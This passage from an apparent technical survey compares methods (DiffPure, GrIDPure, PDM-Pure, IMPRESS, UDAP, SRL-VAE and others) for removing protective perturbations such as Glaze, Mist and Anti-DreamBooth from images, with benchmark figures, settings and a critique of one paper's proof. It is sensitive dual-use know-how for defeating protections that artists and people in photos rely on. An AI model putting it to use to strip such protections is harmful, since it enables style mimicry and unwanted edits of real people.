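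The function $\gamma$ starts at 0 and grows with $t^*$. $C_1$ depends on the number of pixels and the chosen probability, and $C_2$ on how large the denoiser's corrections can get. The second and third terms therefore grow as more noise is added. The first term is the full size of the perturbation for every $t^*$, so the bound gives no reason to add noise. The argument for adding it depends on the shrinking divergence, and the right amount has to be found by experiment.

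In those experiments, accuracy on clean images fell steadily as $t^*$ increased, while accuracy on perturbed images rose and then fell. For small photographs of animals and vehicles, raising $t^*$ from 0.075 to 0.1 improved accuracy on perturbed images from 77.4% to 81.4% but reduced accuracy on clean ones from 91.0% to 89.0%. Faces with perturbations of 16/255 needed much more noise. Raising $t^*$ from 0.4 to 0.5 improved a smile classifier's accuracy on perturbed faces from 55.7% to 59.1% but reduced it on clean faces from 89.8% to 87.6%. An eyeglasses classifier's accuracy on clean faces hardly changed. Heavy cleaning apparently preserves glasses but sometimes alters expressions, which would be a serious fault in a photo editor.

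The perturbations in those tests took DiffPure into account. Ordinary perturbations did far less harm after cleaning. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, perturbations of 4/255 reduced a standard classifier's accuracy to 0%, and DiffPure raised it to 67.0%. Accuracy on clean images put through DiffPure was 67.8%.

*ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off in DiffPure, which uses an off-the-shelf diffusion model, between removing the perturbation and recovering the picture. It instead trains a model to turn noised adversarial images directly back into the clean originals. This training requires examples of perturbed images, so the results may depend on which perturbations the training set contained. An operator who chose ADBM over DiffPure might therefore get less protection against unfamiliar perturbations.

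Cleaning images is harder for generators than for classifiers, because cleaning only has to preserve the label for a classifier, while a generator also reproduces any changes the cleaning made to the picture. Zhao, Duan and colleagues cleaned AdvDM pictures using DiffPure with 50 and 100 noise steps before fine-tuning on them. For faces, 100 steps worked better, lowering FID from 192.9 to 117.7, slightly better than clean portraits. For paintings, 100 steps worked worse, raising FID from 203.5 to 214.2, compared with 201.9 for clean paintings.

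Some implementations also use information about what the image shows. Hönig and colleagues ran DiffPure with Stable Diffusion XL and used an automatically generated caption of each picture as the prompt. An empty prompt would avoid this.

### GrIDPure: small tiles and light passes

The pixel-based diffusion models available for DiffPure often work at a fixed size of 256 by 256. Shrinking a 512 by 512 picture to fit discards three quarters of its pixels. Zhao, Duan and colleagues designed GrIDPure to avoid both this loss and the damage from heavy noise.

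GrIDPure cuts the picture into nine tiles of 256 by 256, spaced 128 pixels apart, so that adjacent tiles share half their area. Only the picture's four corners, each 128 by 128, lie in a single tile, and the method joins them into a tenth. It then adds 10 steps of noise to every tile, denoises the tiles, puts them back in place and averages them wherever they overlap. The averaging hides the seams. Finally, it blends the result $\tilde x_i$ with the picture $x_i$ that went into the pass:

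$$x_{i+1} = (1-\gamma)\,\tilde x_i + \gamma\, x_i$$

with $\gamma = 0.1$ (a blending weight, unrelated to the function in DiffPure's bound). The whole process runs ten times. Each pass blends with the output of the previous pass and not with the upload, so blending slows the changes down without bringing the original perturbation back.

Ten passes of 10 steps add much less noise than one pass of 100, because diffusion schedules add noise slowly at first. Ten steps add noise with a standard deviation of about 6 grey levels, compared with 41 for a hundred steps, and the combined variance of the ten light passes is about a fifth of the single pass's variance. The denoiser also removes the noise between passes. An eyelash or a thin pencil line stays visible under 6 levels of noise, so the denoiser doesn't have to reconstruct it as it would if 41 levels had swamped it.

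Six levels of noise can't mask a perturbation of 8 or 16 levels in a single pass, so GrIDPure uses repeated passes. Each pass brings the image's fine variation a little closer to that of ordinary pictures. Zhao, Duan and colleagues base this approach on the assumption that protective perturbations are mostly high-frequency noise. A perturbation that is coarse or resembles natural texture could survive these light passes more easily than it could survive heavy noise.

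Each part of GrIDPure brought cleaned pictures closer to the originals. DiffPure with 100 steps scored a PSNR of 22.24 dB. Light passes raised this to 23.42 dB, tiling to 27.14 dB, and the complete method to 30.60 dB. LPIPS followed the same order, and most of its improvement, from 0.39 to 0.08, came with tiling. Much of GrIDPure's advantage in detail therefore seems to come from not shrinking the picture.

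The perturbed pictures scored 37.46 dB before cleaning. GrIDPure increased their mean squared error relative to the originals almost fivefold, but the remaining errors no longer disrupted the generator. The method is therefore worth using on perturbed pictures, but it only degrades clean ones. It also removes some of the surface texture of oil paintings.

Xue and Chen found visible lines between tiles in pictures they cleaned with GrIDPure, along with remnants of strong, colourful perturbations. They report a noise level of 0.1, or 100 steps out of 1,000, whereas Zhao, Duan and colleagues recommend 10 steps per pass. If Xue and Chen applied that much noise in every pass, the lines may come more from the setting than from the method.

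### Noisy upscaling

An upscaler enlarges a picture and fills in plausible fine detail. Researchers had previously tried compressing a picture with JPEG to weaken the perturbation, then running a diffusion upscaler to restore the lost quality. Hönig and colleagues found that the upscaler magnified the compression artefacts. They replaced the JPEG step with Gaussian noise and called the method noisy upscaling.

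The difference arises because the Stable Diffusion Upscaler was trained on images with added Gaussian noise and given the noise level as an extra input. It therefore removes added noise along with the perturbation buried in it. JPEG compression leaves the edges of 8 by 8 blocks and faint ripples beside sharp lines. Because these structures are regular, the upscaler tends to render them as part of the scene, making them larger and crisper.

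The procedure needs both steps, because noise alone leaves the perturbation in place and Hönig and colleagues observed that the upscaler alone roughly preserves it. They used noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. When training the upscaler, its developers had also multiplied each picture's pixel values by a factor slightly below 1 before adding noise, as in the DiffPure formula. At this noise strength the factor is 0.995, and leaving it out made no visible difference.

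Like DiffPure, noisy upscaling relies on the added noise to mask the perturbation. It also needs an upscaler trained on such noise, so not every upscaler will work. The results look clean, and viewers in the group's user study rated cleaned artworks about as highly as untouched ones, but those ratings don't show that the restored detail is correct. An upscaler can add convincing pores to a face or letters to a distant sign that weren't in the original, so a service that edits photographs of real people should check for invented detail separately.

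### PDM-Pure and the case for working on pixels

DiffPure and GrIDPure both use diffusion models that work directly on pixels, which Xue and Chen argue is why they succeed. In a latent diffusion model, the encoder can magnify a small change to the image. Xue and Chen cite measurements in which the latent changed up to ten times as much as the pixels. Even AdvDM, which raises the denoiser's error, has to act through the encoder. A pixel model has no encoder, so its denoiser receives the perturbation at its original size, mixed with random noise of the kind it learned to remove.

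To test this, Xue and Chen computed perturbations separately against three latent models and three pixel models, each time with full access to the model under attack. They then had each model edit the clean and the perturbed pictures with SDEdit. The FID scores for a budget of 16/255 were as follows (comparisons make sense only within a row):

| Model | Works on | Edits of clean pictures | Edits of perturbed pictures |
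|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | latents | 44 | 225 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | latents | 45 | 226 |
| DiT-XL | latents | 131 | 220 |
| Guided Diffusion | pixels | 109 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd-IF, stage I | pixels | 186 | 188 |
| DeepFloyd-IF, stage II | pixels | 85 | 86 |

The latent models failed under attack, but the pixel models were barely affected. The choice of denoiser doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the latent models included both DiT-XL, which uses a transformer, and the Stable Diffusion models, which use a U-Net, an older network design. Two more elaborate attacks, including PhotoGuard's full-pipeline version, also failed on pixel models, although Xue and Chen give only example pictures as evidence.

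Nie and colleagues had already seen a similar result when they computed perturbations to push DiffPure's output as far as possible from its input, ignoring the classifier behind it. The classifier still got 85.0% of the perturbed images right, compared with 89.0% of clean ones.

This is strong evidence for the purpose of cleaning, because a sanitiser's task is usually easier than the one these models were given: the perturbations it receives target another model's encoder, not the sanitiser itself. But some trace of the perturbation, or of the effort to remove it, evidently remained in the experiment. At 16/255, edits by Guided Diffusion and by the second stage of DeepFloyd-IF were slightly further from the originals in LPIPS when the input was perturbed (0.26 against 0.21, and 0.21 against 0.15). The failure of existing attacks also doesn't prove that no attack on a pixel model can work.

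PDM-Pure applies this idea using DeepFloyd-IF, a model trained on 1.2 billion captioned images that generates images in three stages of increasing resolution. PDM-Pure skips the first stage, which would reduce everything to 64 by 64 pixels. It makes two copies of the uploaded image, one at 256 by 256 and one at 64 by 64, and adds noise to the larger copy. The second stage denoises this copy, using the smaller one as a guide to the overall layout. The third stage enlarges the result to 1,024 by 1,024, and ordinary resizing then restores the original dimensions. The model needs a prompt, but PDM-Pure uses the same general one for every image, so the method is still content-agnostic.

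For AdvDM at 16/255, PDM-Pure reduced the FID of edits from 297 to 161, about the level of clean pictures (166), while GrIDPure reached 200. Xue and Chen attribute the difference to PDM-Pure's stronger model, since GrIDPure's was trained only on ImageNet. But PDM-Pure loses some fidelity, because it reduces a 512 by 512 picture to a quarter of its pixels and its third stage has to generate the rest. For larger pictures, Xue and Chen clean one patch at a time.

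PDM-Pure, like DiffPure, requires choosing a noise level. At $t^*=0.01$ some of the perturbation survived, at 0.2 the details of a painting blurred, and 0.1 worked well. Xue and Chen say the best value varies somewhat with the picture and the perturbation, and they suggest running a few trials first. A service that cleans every upload automatically can't do that, so it has to use one value, which will be too weak for some pictures and too strong for others.

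Latent models are less reliable than pixel models for cleaning, though the evidence is mixed. When Xue and Chen used a latent model instead of a pixel model, the FID of edits was 300 for AdvDM and 385 for PhotoGuard, no better than without cleaning. They attribute this to perturbations transferring well between latent models. Yet Hönig and colleagues got useful results from DiffPure with Stable Diffusion XL, also a latent model. Their perturbations were weaker, with a budget of 8/255 where they could set one, and Stable Diffusion XL's autoencoder was trained separately from that of earlier versions, so perturbations may carry over to it less well. Noisy upscaling is also consistent with Xue and Chen's explanation, because the Stable Diffusion Upscaler, although it produces its output through a latent, feeds the uploaded picture to the denoiser as pixels, without passing it through an encoder.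 An operator who wants to clean with a latent model should at least choose one whose encoder is unrelated to the editor's.

### Time per picture

Published running times come from different graphics cards and picture sizes, so they support only rough comparisons:

| Method | Time per picture | Hardware | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 0.14 seconds | processor only | Hönig and colleagues |
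| DiffPure, 50 steps | 5.6 seconds | V100 | Nie and colleagues |
| DiffPure, 100 steps | 11.1 seconds | V100 | Nie and colleagues |
| DiffPure, 150 steps | 17.1 seconds | V100 | Nie and colleagues |
| PDM-Pure | 30 seconds | A6000 | Xue and Chen |
| DiffPure with Stable Diffusion XL | 48 seconds | A6000 | Hönig and colleagues |
| GrIDPure | about 2 minutes | V100 | Zhao, Duan and colleagues |
| GrIDPure | 3 minutes | RTX 3090 | Zhao, Zhai and colleagues |
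| Noisy upscaling | 217 seconds | A6000 | Hönig and colleagues |

Hönig and colleagues needed 15 seconds to generate an image on the same type of card, so noisy upscaling takes about fourteen times as long as generation. This makes it too slow for most interactive editors, but the delay matters much less for fine-tuning. Cleaning 18 pictures, the number they used per artist, would take a little over an hour.

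*Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) calls the repeated denoising steps a "critical bottleneck" for this family of methods. Much of the variation in the table comes from the number of steps. DiffPure's running time rises in proportion to $t^*$. GrIDPure runs the network 1,000 times per image, because it denoises ten tiles for ten steps in each of ten passes, although several graphics cards can process the tiles in parallel. PDM-Pure spaces its steps further apart and needs only ten for the cleaning itself, but it uses 22 GB of graphics memory, more than many consumer cards have.

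## Cleaning by reducing the model's reconstruction error

JPEG compression, DiffPure and GrIDPure clean a picture without using the model that will later edit it. Another approach encodes the picture, runs it through that model without a prompt, and decodes the result. A clean picture comes back almost unchanged, while a perturbed one often comes back looking different. The sanitiser then adjusts the picture until it comes back almost unchanged.

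An encoder attack can push a portrait's latent towards that of a grey square. The decoder works only from the latent, so it then returns a greyish image that no longer matches the portrait. A perturbation that raises the denoiser's error may move the latent much less, so encoding and decoding the image might reveal the perturbation only if the denoiser is also used.

### IMPRESS

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *IMPRESS*, show the effect on a painting by Monet. The model reconstructed the clean painting roughly unchanged. When they added a Glaze perturbation, the reconstruction looked more like Picasso's Cubism, the style they had set as Glaze's target.

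Their method searches for a cleaned image $x_{\text{pur}}$ that meets two conditions:

$$\min_{x_{\text{pur}}}\ \lVert x_{\text{pur}} - \mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(x_{\text{pur}}))\rVert_2^2 \;+\; a\cdot\max\big(\text{LPIPS}(x_{\text{pur}}, x_{\text{adv}}) - \Delta,\ 0\big)$$

The first term is small when the image is close to its reconstruction. The second keeps the image close to the upload, and is zero unless the perceptual distance between them exceeds $\Delta$, which Cao and colleagues set to 0.1. The weight $a$ balances the two terms. Cao and colleagues wanted to include the diffusion steps in the first term but found the result too hard to optimise, so the term uses only the encoder and decoder. IMPRESS is content-agnostic because it takes no prompt or style label. It adjusts the pixels for 1,000 to 3,000 steps, which takes an average of 141 seconds per image.

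IMPRESS was tested on the work of eight painters. Stable Diffusion was fine-tuned on 24 works by each painter, and a classifier then predicted the genre of the generated pictures. The correct genre was among its top three predictions for 90.8% of pictures after training on clean paintings, 42.5% after training on Glaze-perturbed ones, and 87.0% after training on perturbed paintings cleaned with IMPRESS. A second classifier gave 95.4%, 42.9% and 82.3%. These are averages, and cleaning worked less well for some painters. For Camille Pissarro, the second classifier's figures were 100%, 5% and 61%.

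IMPRESS helped less with editing. On 80 photographs protected with PhotoGuard's full-pipeline perturbations, it raised the PSNR of edits from 14.24 to 15.61 dB, while JPEG compression reached 15.51 dB. There was little more to gain, since even clean photographs put through IMPRESS scored only 16.70 dB. Cao and colleagues conclude from the 16.70 dB score that IMPRESS hardly affects clean images, but it also means that edits of a clean photograph put through IMPRESS differed a good deal from edits of the untouched one.

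The makers of Glaze, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023), replied within months in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*. They tried the method on two living artists, Karla Ortiz and Kim Van Deun, whose work the base model had learned less well than Monet's. Models trained on the cleaned pictures produced obvious artefacts, as did models trained on cleaned works by Ivan Aivazovsky and Ivan Shishkin, two historical painters with smooth surfaces. Cleaning also blurred unperturbed artworks by removing their texture. The group has a stake in the outcome, gives example pictures instead of measurements, and used a larger Glaze budget than Cao and colleagues (0.07 against 0.05). Its objection to the genre classifier still holds, because a very bad Cubist painting counts as Cubist and the score can therefore recover without any recovery in quality.

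### A round trip through the denoiser

Including the denoiser requires a way of adding noise that the denoiser can take out again. Random noise is unsuitable because each draw leads to a slightly different picture. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, introduced a sampler, DDIM, that can run without randomness, so a given noisy latent always produces the same picture. With $\sigma_t=\sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t}$, one denoising step is

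$$\frac{z_{t-1}}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}} = \frac{z_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} - (\sigma_t-\sigma_{t-1})\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$$

Running this backwards, from picture to noise, means solving for $z_t$. But $z_t$ also appears inside the denoiser, so there is no direct solution. DDIM inversion uses the latent it already has:

$$\frac{z_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} \approx \frac{z_{t-1}}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}} + (\sigma_t-\sigma_{t-1})\,\epsilon_\theta(z_{t-1},t,c)$$

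If the steps are small, $z_{t-1}$ and $z_t$ are nearly equal, so the substitution usually causes little error. But in *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani (2026) tested models that work on pixels and found large errors in the first inversion steps, where the picture contains almost no noise, even with 1,000 steps in total. A clean picture therefore has some reconstruction error too, and a sanitiser needs a measure of how much is normal.

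### UDAP

Zheng and colleagues presented UDAP, short for Universal Diffusion Adversarial Purification, at the AAAI conference in January 2026. It encodes the upload $x$ as $z_0=\mathcal{E}(x)$, inverts this latent for 10 steps of a 20-step schedule, denoises it for 10 steps, decodes the result and compares it with the upload:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DDIM}}(z_0) = \big\lVert \mathcal{D}\big(p_\theta(q_\theta(z_0))\big) - x \big\rVert_2^2$$

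Here $q_\theta$ stands for the inversion and $p_\theta$ for the denoising. The gradient of this loss shows how to change the latent $z_0$ so that the reconstruction moves closer to the upload. UDAP repeatedly updates $z_0$ without changing the model's weights. It stops when the loss is at or below a threshold $\tau$, or after 100 rounds, and then decodes $z_0$ directly to get the cleaned picture.

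The denoiser expects a prompt, but Zheng and colleagues left it empty during cleaning, so UDAP as they ran it is content-agnostic.

They set $\tau$ to 0.004, the average loss of 1,000 clean ImageNet pictures. In a separate comparison, the average reconstruction error was also 0.004 for clean images, but 0.034 for images perturbed with Anti-DreamBooth, 0.056 for Mist and 0.669 for PID. Even Anti-DreamBooth, which targets the denoiser, raised the error to more than eight times the clean average. However, the error is a poor guide to the harm. Images perturbed with Mist had a higher error than those perturbed with Anti-DreamBooth, but did far less damage to the DreamBooth models that Zheng and colleagues trained.

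UDAP's loss compares the reconstruction with the perturbed upload because the clean original isn't available. Even a latent that reproduced the original perfectly would therefore have a loss equal to the mean square of the perturbation. At a budget of 16/255, that can reach 0.0039 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, or 0.016 if they run from −1 to 1. With a strong perturbation, the loop could keep running after the latent is clean, and later rounds might start putting the perturbation back. This didn't visibly happen with Anti-DreamBooth, where running all 100 rounds gave the best identity scores, but an operator who expects stronger perturbations should check for it.

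### Results on faces

Zheng and colleagues took four pictures each of 100 people from two collections of face photographs, CelebA-HQ and VGGFace2, and trained DreamBooth models on clean, perturbed and cleaned versions. They generated 80 portraits per model and measured identity similarity, which is how closely a face-recognition network matches the generated face to the real person (higher is better). The table gives that score for the CelebA-HQ faces, with FID in brackets:

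| Perturbation | No cleaning | DiffPure | GrIDPure | UDAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.02 (414) | 0.42 (239) | 0.48 (206) | 0.57 (186) |
| Mist | 0.51 (273) | 0.56 (224) | 0.58 (186) | 0.61 (163) |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.40 (342) | 0.58 (206) | 0.58 (159) | 0.62 (143) |
| Anti-Diffusion | 0.25 (258) | 0.33 (356) | 0.46 (235) | 0.51 (203) |
| MetaCloak | 0.03 (405) | 0.31 (333) | 0.35 (326) | 0.53 (265) |

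Models trained on clean pictures scored 0.63 (142). UDAP came closest to this in every row. DiffPure and GrIDPure ran at their default settings, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

Any effect that remains after UDAP should be judged against clean pictures that have also been through UDAP, which scored 0.62 (144). By that standard, UDAP removed all of the measured effect of Anti-DreamBooth but left some of PID's. The most harm remained with Anti-Diffusion and MetaCloak, whose perturbations were designed to survive cleaning. After UDAP, a face detector found no face in 24% of the portraits from MetaCloak pictures, compared with 9% for clean ones.

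UDAP can clean an image using a different version of Stable Diffusion from the one used to compute the perturbation. Zheng and colleagues computed Anti-DreamBooth perturbations on versions 1.4 and 2.1 and cleaned the perturbed images with each version, and identity similarity stayed between 0.61 and 0.64. But the early versions of Stable Diffusion have closely related autoencoders, so these results are weak evidence about cleaning with an unrelated model.

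They also tested the finished DreamBooth models with other prompts. Cleaning raised identity similarity from 0.13 to 0.44 for "facial close-up of sks person" ("sks" is the made-up word that stands for the subject) and from 0.11 to 0.33 for a yawning face. They give no scores for clean training pictures with these prompts, so some of the remaining shortfall may come from the prompts.

Running UDAP on clean images seems to have little effect on what DreamBooth generates after training, where identity similarity fell from 0.63 to 0.62 and FID rose from 142.4 to 144.5. These figures don't measure the quality of the cleaned pictures themselves. Every picture that UDAP returns has passed through the encoder and decoder, which lose some fine detail even when the loop stops early. A DreamBooth model can learn a face from slightly softened portraits, but someone who uploads a photograph to change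 its background would get the softened version back. All of these tests used faces.

### The stopping threshold and the time it saves

Without a threshold, UDAP would spend as long on clean pictures as on perturbed ones. To test different values, Zheng and colleagues used 50 people with two clean pictures and two Anti-DreamBooth pictures each:

| Stopping rule | Identity similarity | FID | Seconds per picture |
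|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.002 | 0.66 | 146.7 | 18 |
| Threshold 0.003 | 0.66 | 144.8 | 7 |
| Threshold 0.004 | 0.63 | 145.7 | 3 |
| Threshold 0.005 | 0.28 | 232.9 | 2 |
| Always 50 rounds | 0.22 | 164.5 | 8 |
| Always 100 rounds | 0.68 | 144.3 | 15 |

Raising the threshold from 0.004 to 0.005 saved one second but cut identity similarity by more than half. The recommended setting is therefore close to one that fails. The threshold is also an average over ImageNet photographs, and other kinds of picture may have a different normal error. An operator would do better to re-estimate the threshold on typical uploads and start somewhat lower. In this test, 0.003 would have left more margin but taken about twice as long.

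The two bad results are strange. In another of the paper's tests, models trained entirely on uncleaned Anti-DreamBooth pictures scored 0.40. A half-clean training set that also received some cleaning should not do worse than that. The two tests used different sets of pictures, which may account for part of the difference. A half-optimised latent may also do more damage than the original perturbation, or the table may contain an error. Zheng and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy. If stopping too early does make results worse, UDAP at a badly chosen setting is more harmful than no cleaning.

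Cleaning 400 pictures took about 20 minutes on eight A6000 graphics cards, which is 3 seconds per picture, or about 24 GPU-seconds. A service with one such card should therefore expect to clean a picture in roughly 24 seconds, slightly less than the 30 seconds Xue and Chen report for PDM-Pure on the same type of card. If the times in the table also refer to eight cards, running all 100 rounds takes about 120 GPU-seconds. The method is slow because each round runs the denoiser 20 times and then computes gradients back through all 20 runs.

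### Must every perturbed image reconstruct badly?

Zheng and colleagues offer a proof that any successful perturbation, whichever part of the model it targets, causes a large reconstruction error, but the proof is incorrect. If it were correct, every harmful perturbation would show up in UDAP's loss.

The proof begins by defining success. A perturbation $\delta$ works if it changes the denoiser's output by at least a clearly perceptible amount $Q$:

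$$\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_{\text{adv}},t,c)\rVert \ge Q$$

It then treats inversion as a single jump, $x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x,t,c)$. The difference between the inverted clean and perturbed images is then a sum of two vectors, one from the perturbation and one from the change in the denoiser's output. According to the proof, the length of this sum is at least $\lVert\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\delta+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,Q\rVert$. That doesn't follow. The expression adds an array, $\delta$, to a single number, $Q$, and it ignores the possibility that the two vectors point in opposite directions and partly cancel. The most one can conclude is

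$$\lVert x_t-x_t^{\text{adv}}\rVert \;\ge\; \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;Q-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;\lVert\delta\rVert$$

This mistake can be fixed. As $t$ approaches the last step, $\bar\alpha_t$ approaches 0 and the right-hand side approaches $Q$, as the proof needs. But the experiments invert only halfway, where $\bar\alpha_t$ is about 0.28 in Stable Diffusion's usual schedule and the bound becomes roughly $0.85\,Q-0.53\,\lVert\delta\rVert$. In a latent diffusion model, $\delta$ must also be the change in the latent, because the denoiser operates on latents rather than pixels. An encoder attack makes that change large, so the bound may be useless.

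The next step of the proof can't be repaired. It assumes that denoising exactly undoes inversion, and uses this to argue that the reconstruction $\hat x_{\text{adv}}$ is an ordinary picture far from $x_{\text{adv}}$. But the same assumption applies to the perturbed image, so $\hat x_{\text{adv}}=x_{\text{adv}}$ and the reconstruction error is zero.

The last step relies on a Lipschitz constant $L_t$, the largest factor by which inversion can stretch the distance between two images. From it the proof derives

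$$\lVert x_{\text{adv}}-\hat x_{\text{adv}}\rVert \ge \frac{Q}{L_t}$$

and then takes $L_t$ to be much smaller than 1, which would make the error much larger than $Q$. For this it cites Yang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Lipschitz Singularities in Diffusion Models*. Their result concerns something else. It describes how sharply the denoiser's output changes with the time step, not with the image, and it applies near $t=0$, not near the last step. The constant they study also grows without limit.

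A small $L_t$ would contradict the proof's starting point. In the proof, inversion turns a distance of $\lVert\delta\rVert$ between the clean and perturbed images into a distance of about $Q$. So $L_t$ must be at least about $Q/\lVert\delta\rVert$, and the guaranteed error $Q/L_t$ can be no larger than about $\lVert\delta\rVert$. Suppose the perturbation has size 1 and changes the output by 10. Then $L_t$ is at least 10, and the guaranteed error is at most 1. The derivation also replaces $x$ with $x_{\text{adv}}$, which can introduce an error of the same size, so the proof no longer guarantees any error.

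The measurements are good evidence for a narrower claim. Images with any of three quite different perturbations had much higher reconstruction error on average than clean images, and reducing the error improved DreamBooth training for all five perturbations tested. The averages have no measure of spread, so an operator can't tell from them how many perturbed images would fall below the threshold. A high error is a reason to suspect an upload, but an upload with a low error could still be perturbed.

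Other work suggests that the size of the effect varies a lot. *DIA* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2025) tested perturbations on nine editing methods, most of which rely on DDIM inversion, and measured how well the edits preserved the parts of the picture they should have left alone. PSNR for those parts was 24.4 dB with clean pictures, 21.4 dB with Glaze, 19.7 dB with PhotoGuard and 16.3 dB with DIA's own perturbation, which directly maximises the error of a DDIM round trip. Perturbations designed for other purposes evidently disturb that round trip less. Hong and colleagues also found that perturbations lose much of their effect when the editor takes more, smaller steps. UDAP's 20-step schedule matches the shortest they tried, so a finer schedule might bring the errors of clean and perturbed pictures closer together.

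Cao and colleagues tried to design a perturbation that does harm and still reconstructs well by adding the IMPRESS consistency term to Glaze's objective. With a moderate weight on that term, the perturbation worked as well as before, reducing genre accuracy to 40.8%, but IMPRESS still brought accuracy back up to 81.9%. With a very large weight, accuracy was 77.1% even before cleaning, so the perturbation had lost most of its effect. These results suggest that the two aims conflict, at least for Glaze and a loss that involves only the autoencoder. Cao and colleagues attribute part of the failure to the difficulty of balancing three objectives at once, which a better optimiser might overcome.

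## Retraining the encoder and testing the decoder's stability

IMPRESS and UDAP adjust each picture until the model can reconstruct it, which takes seconds or minutes. An operator who controls the model can instead retrain its encoder so that it maps a perturbed picture to roughly the right latent. The training happens once, and uploads take no longer to process than before.

Retraining the encoder makes sense because most perturbations depend on it. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) describes small experiments that applied the perturbation directly to the latent, so that only the denoiser could be attacked. Without the encoder's gradients, projected gradient descent did much less damage.

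### SRL-VAE: training on perturbed pictures

Adversarial training, which means training a model on perturbed examples, is a standard way to harden image classifiers. In *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, Lee, Kim and colleagues apply it to Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and call the result SRL-VAE. (A VAE, or variational autoencoder, is the type whose encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each entry of the latent.)

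Each training step first attacks the current encoder, looking for the perturbation that most damages the reconstruction of a training picture $x$:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le 8/255}\ \ell\big(\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}_\theta(x+\delta)),\,x\big), \qquad \ell(a,b)=\text{MSE}(a,b)+\lambda\,\text{LPIPS}(a,b)$$

The step then adjusts the encoder's weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$\ell\big(\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}_\theta(x+\delta^*)),\,x\big) + \alpha\Big(\lVert\mu_\theta(x)-\mu_0(x)\rVert_2^2+\lVert\log\sigma^2_\theta(x)-\log\sigma^2_0(x)\rVert_2^2\Big)$$

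$\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the encoder's mean and variance, and the subscript 0 marks the original encoder. The first term is small when the perturbed picture decodes to the clean one. The bracketed term, which Lee and colleagues call the originality loss, is small when the encoder still maps a clean picture to its old latent. Without this term, the encoder could learn a new arrangement of latents that the existing denoiser was not trained on. The decoder stays frozen so that it can still decode what the denoiser produces.

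Training took about seven hours on four A5000 graphics cards, with 100,000 pictures from a public collection. On 5,000 photographs from the COCO dataset, the PSNR of clean reconstructions rose from 23.68 to 24.46 dB, or about 16% less squared error. LPIPS worsened slightly, from 0.14 to 0.15. The pattern was nearly the same on ImageNet. Higher PSNR with worse LPIPS often means slight blurring, though FID also improved on both datasets.

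Lee and colleagues credit adversarial training for the better reconstructions. But they did not give a second encoder the same amount of extra training on clean pictures, so the gain may come partly from the extra training. The original autoencoder was also trained with a loss that rewards realistic-looking detail, which they left out at this stage in favour of accuracy.

They tested editing on 100 ImageNet pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5, comparing edits of perturbed pictures with edits of clean ones:

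| Perturbation | Budget | FID, original encoder | FID, SRL-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 16/255 | 221.1 | 68.42 |
| Mist | 8/255 | 146.1 | 60.50 |
| Glaze | strongest setting | 86.40 | 57.32 |

These are large improvements. The scores with SRL-VAE are also close together, although the original damage varied widely, so some of the remaining distance may have little to do with the perturbations. FID on so few pictures can be high even when the differences are harmless. Lee and colleagues don't say whether they used the original encoder or the new one to make the clean edits for comparison. If they used the new one, the test doesn't measure any harm that SRL-VAE does to clean edits.

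For the Nightshade test, they fine-tuned a diffusion model on 10,000 pictures, including poisoned ones such as cakes altered to resemble cars. They counted the attack as successful when a generated picture had low CLIP similarity to its prompt. With the original encoder, the attack often succeeded even when a small share of the pictures was poisoned. With SRL-VAE, the success rate stayed low, even at a perturbation budget of 15/255, nearly twice the budget used in training.

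Lowering the weight $\alpha$ makes the encoder more robust but less compatible with the denoiser. When Lee and colleagues reconstructed PhotoGuard pictures, the original encoder scored 19.67 dB, while SRL-VAE scored 21.79 dB with $\alpha=0.1$, 27.23 dB with 0.01 and 28.38 dB with 0.001. They chose 0.01. Dropping the originality loss raised the PSNR of clean COCO pictures from 24.46 to 26.55 dB but worsened LPIPS from 0.15 to 0.23 and FID from 7.92 to 15.46. They give no clean-picture scores for 0.1 or 0.001, so an operator who wants more robustness than 0.01 provides would have to measure how a lower weight affects clean pictures.

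### Old perturbations and a new encoder

Lee and colleagues do not say that they recomputed the perturbations against SRL-VAE. They describe editing "these same protected images" with it, which suggests that they tested both encoders on one set of images, with perturbations computed against the original encoder. They could not have recomputed Glaze's perturbations against the new encoder, because Glaze is a closed program.

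The editing results therefore show that existing perturbations mostly fail on the new encoder. This helps an operator who keeps the new weights private and mainly receives pictures altered with public tools. If the weights are public, anyone can compute a new perturbation against them. SRL-VAE may resist some of these new perturbations, because every training step used attacks computed against the encoder's current weights. But the training attacks used ten gradient steps and a budget of 8/255, while published protections often use 100 steps and 16/255.

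Lee and colleagues also moved input pictures in two random directions and found that SRL-VAE's latents changed more smoothly than the original encoder's. Testing random directions is a poor substitute for testing the worst one, as Salman and colleagues showed with random noise.

### VAE-Trans: training on random noise

Zhao and colleagues, who built EditorClean, also made a much simpler hardened encoder called VAE-Trans. They added Gaussian noise $\eta$ with a standard deviation of 0.1 to about 2,000 public pictures and trained a copy of the encoder, $\tilde{\mathcal{E}}$, to output the latent that the original gives for the clean picture:

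$$\min_{\tilde{\mathcal{E}}}\ \frac{1}{d}\,\lVert \tilde{\mathcal{E}}(x+\eta)-\mathcal{E}(x)\rVert_2^2$$

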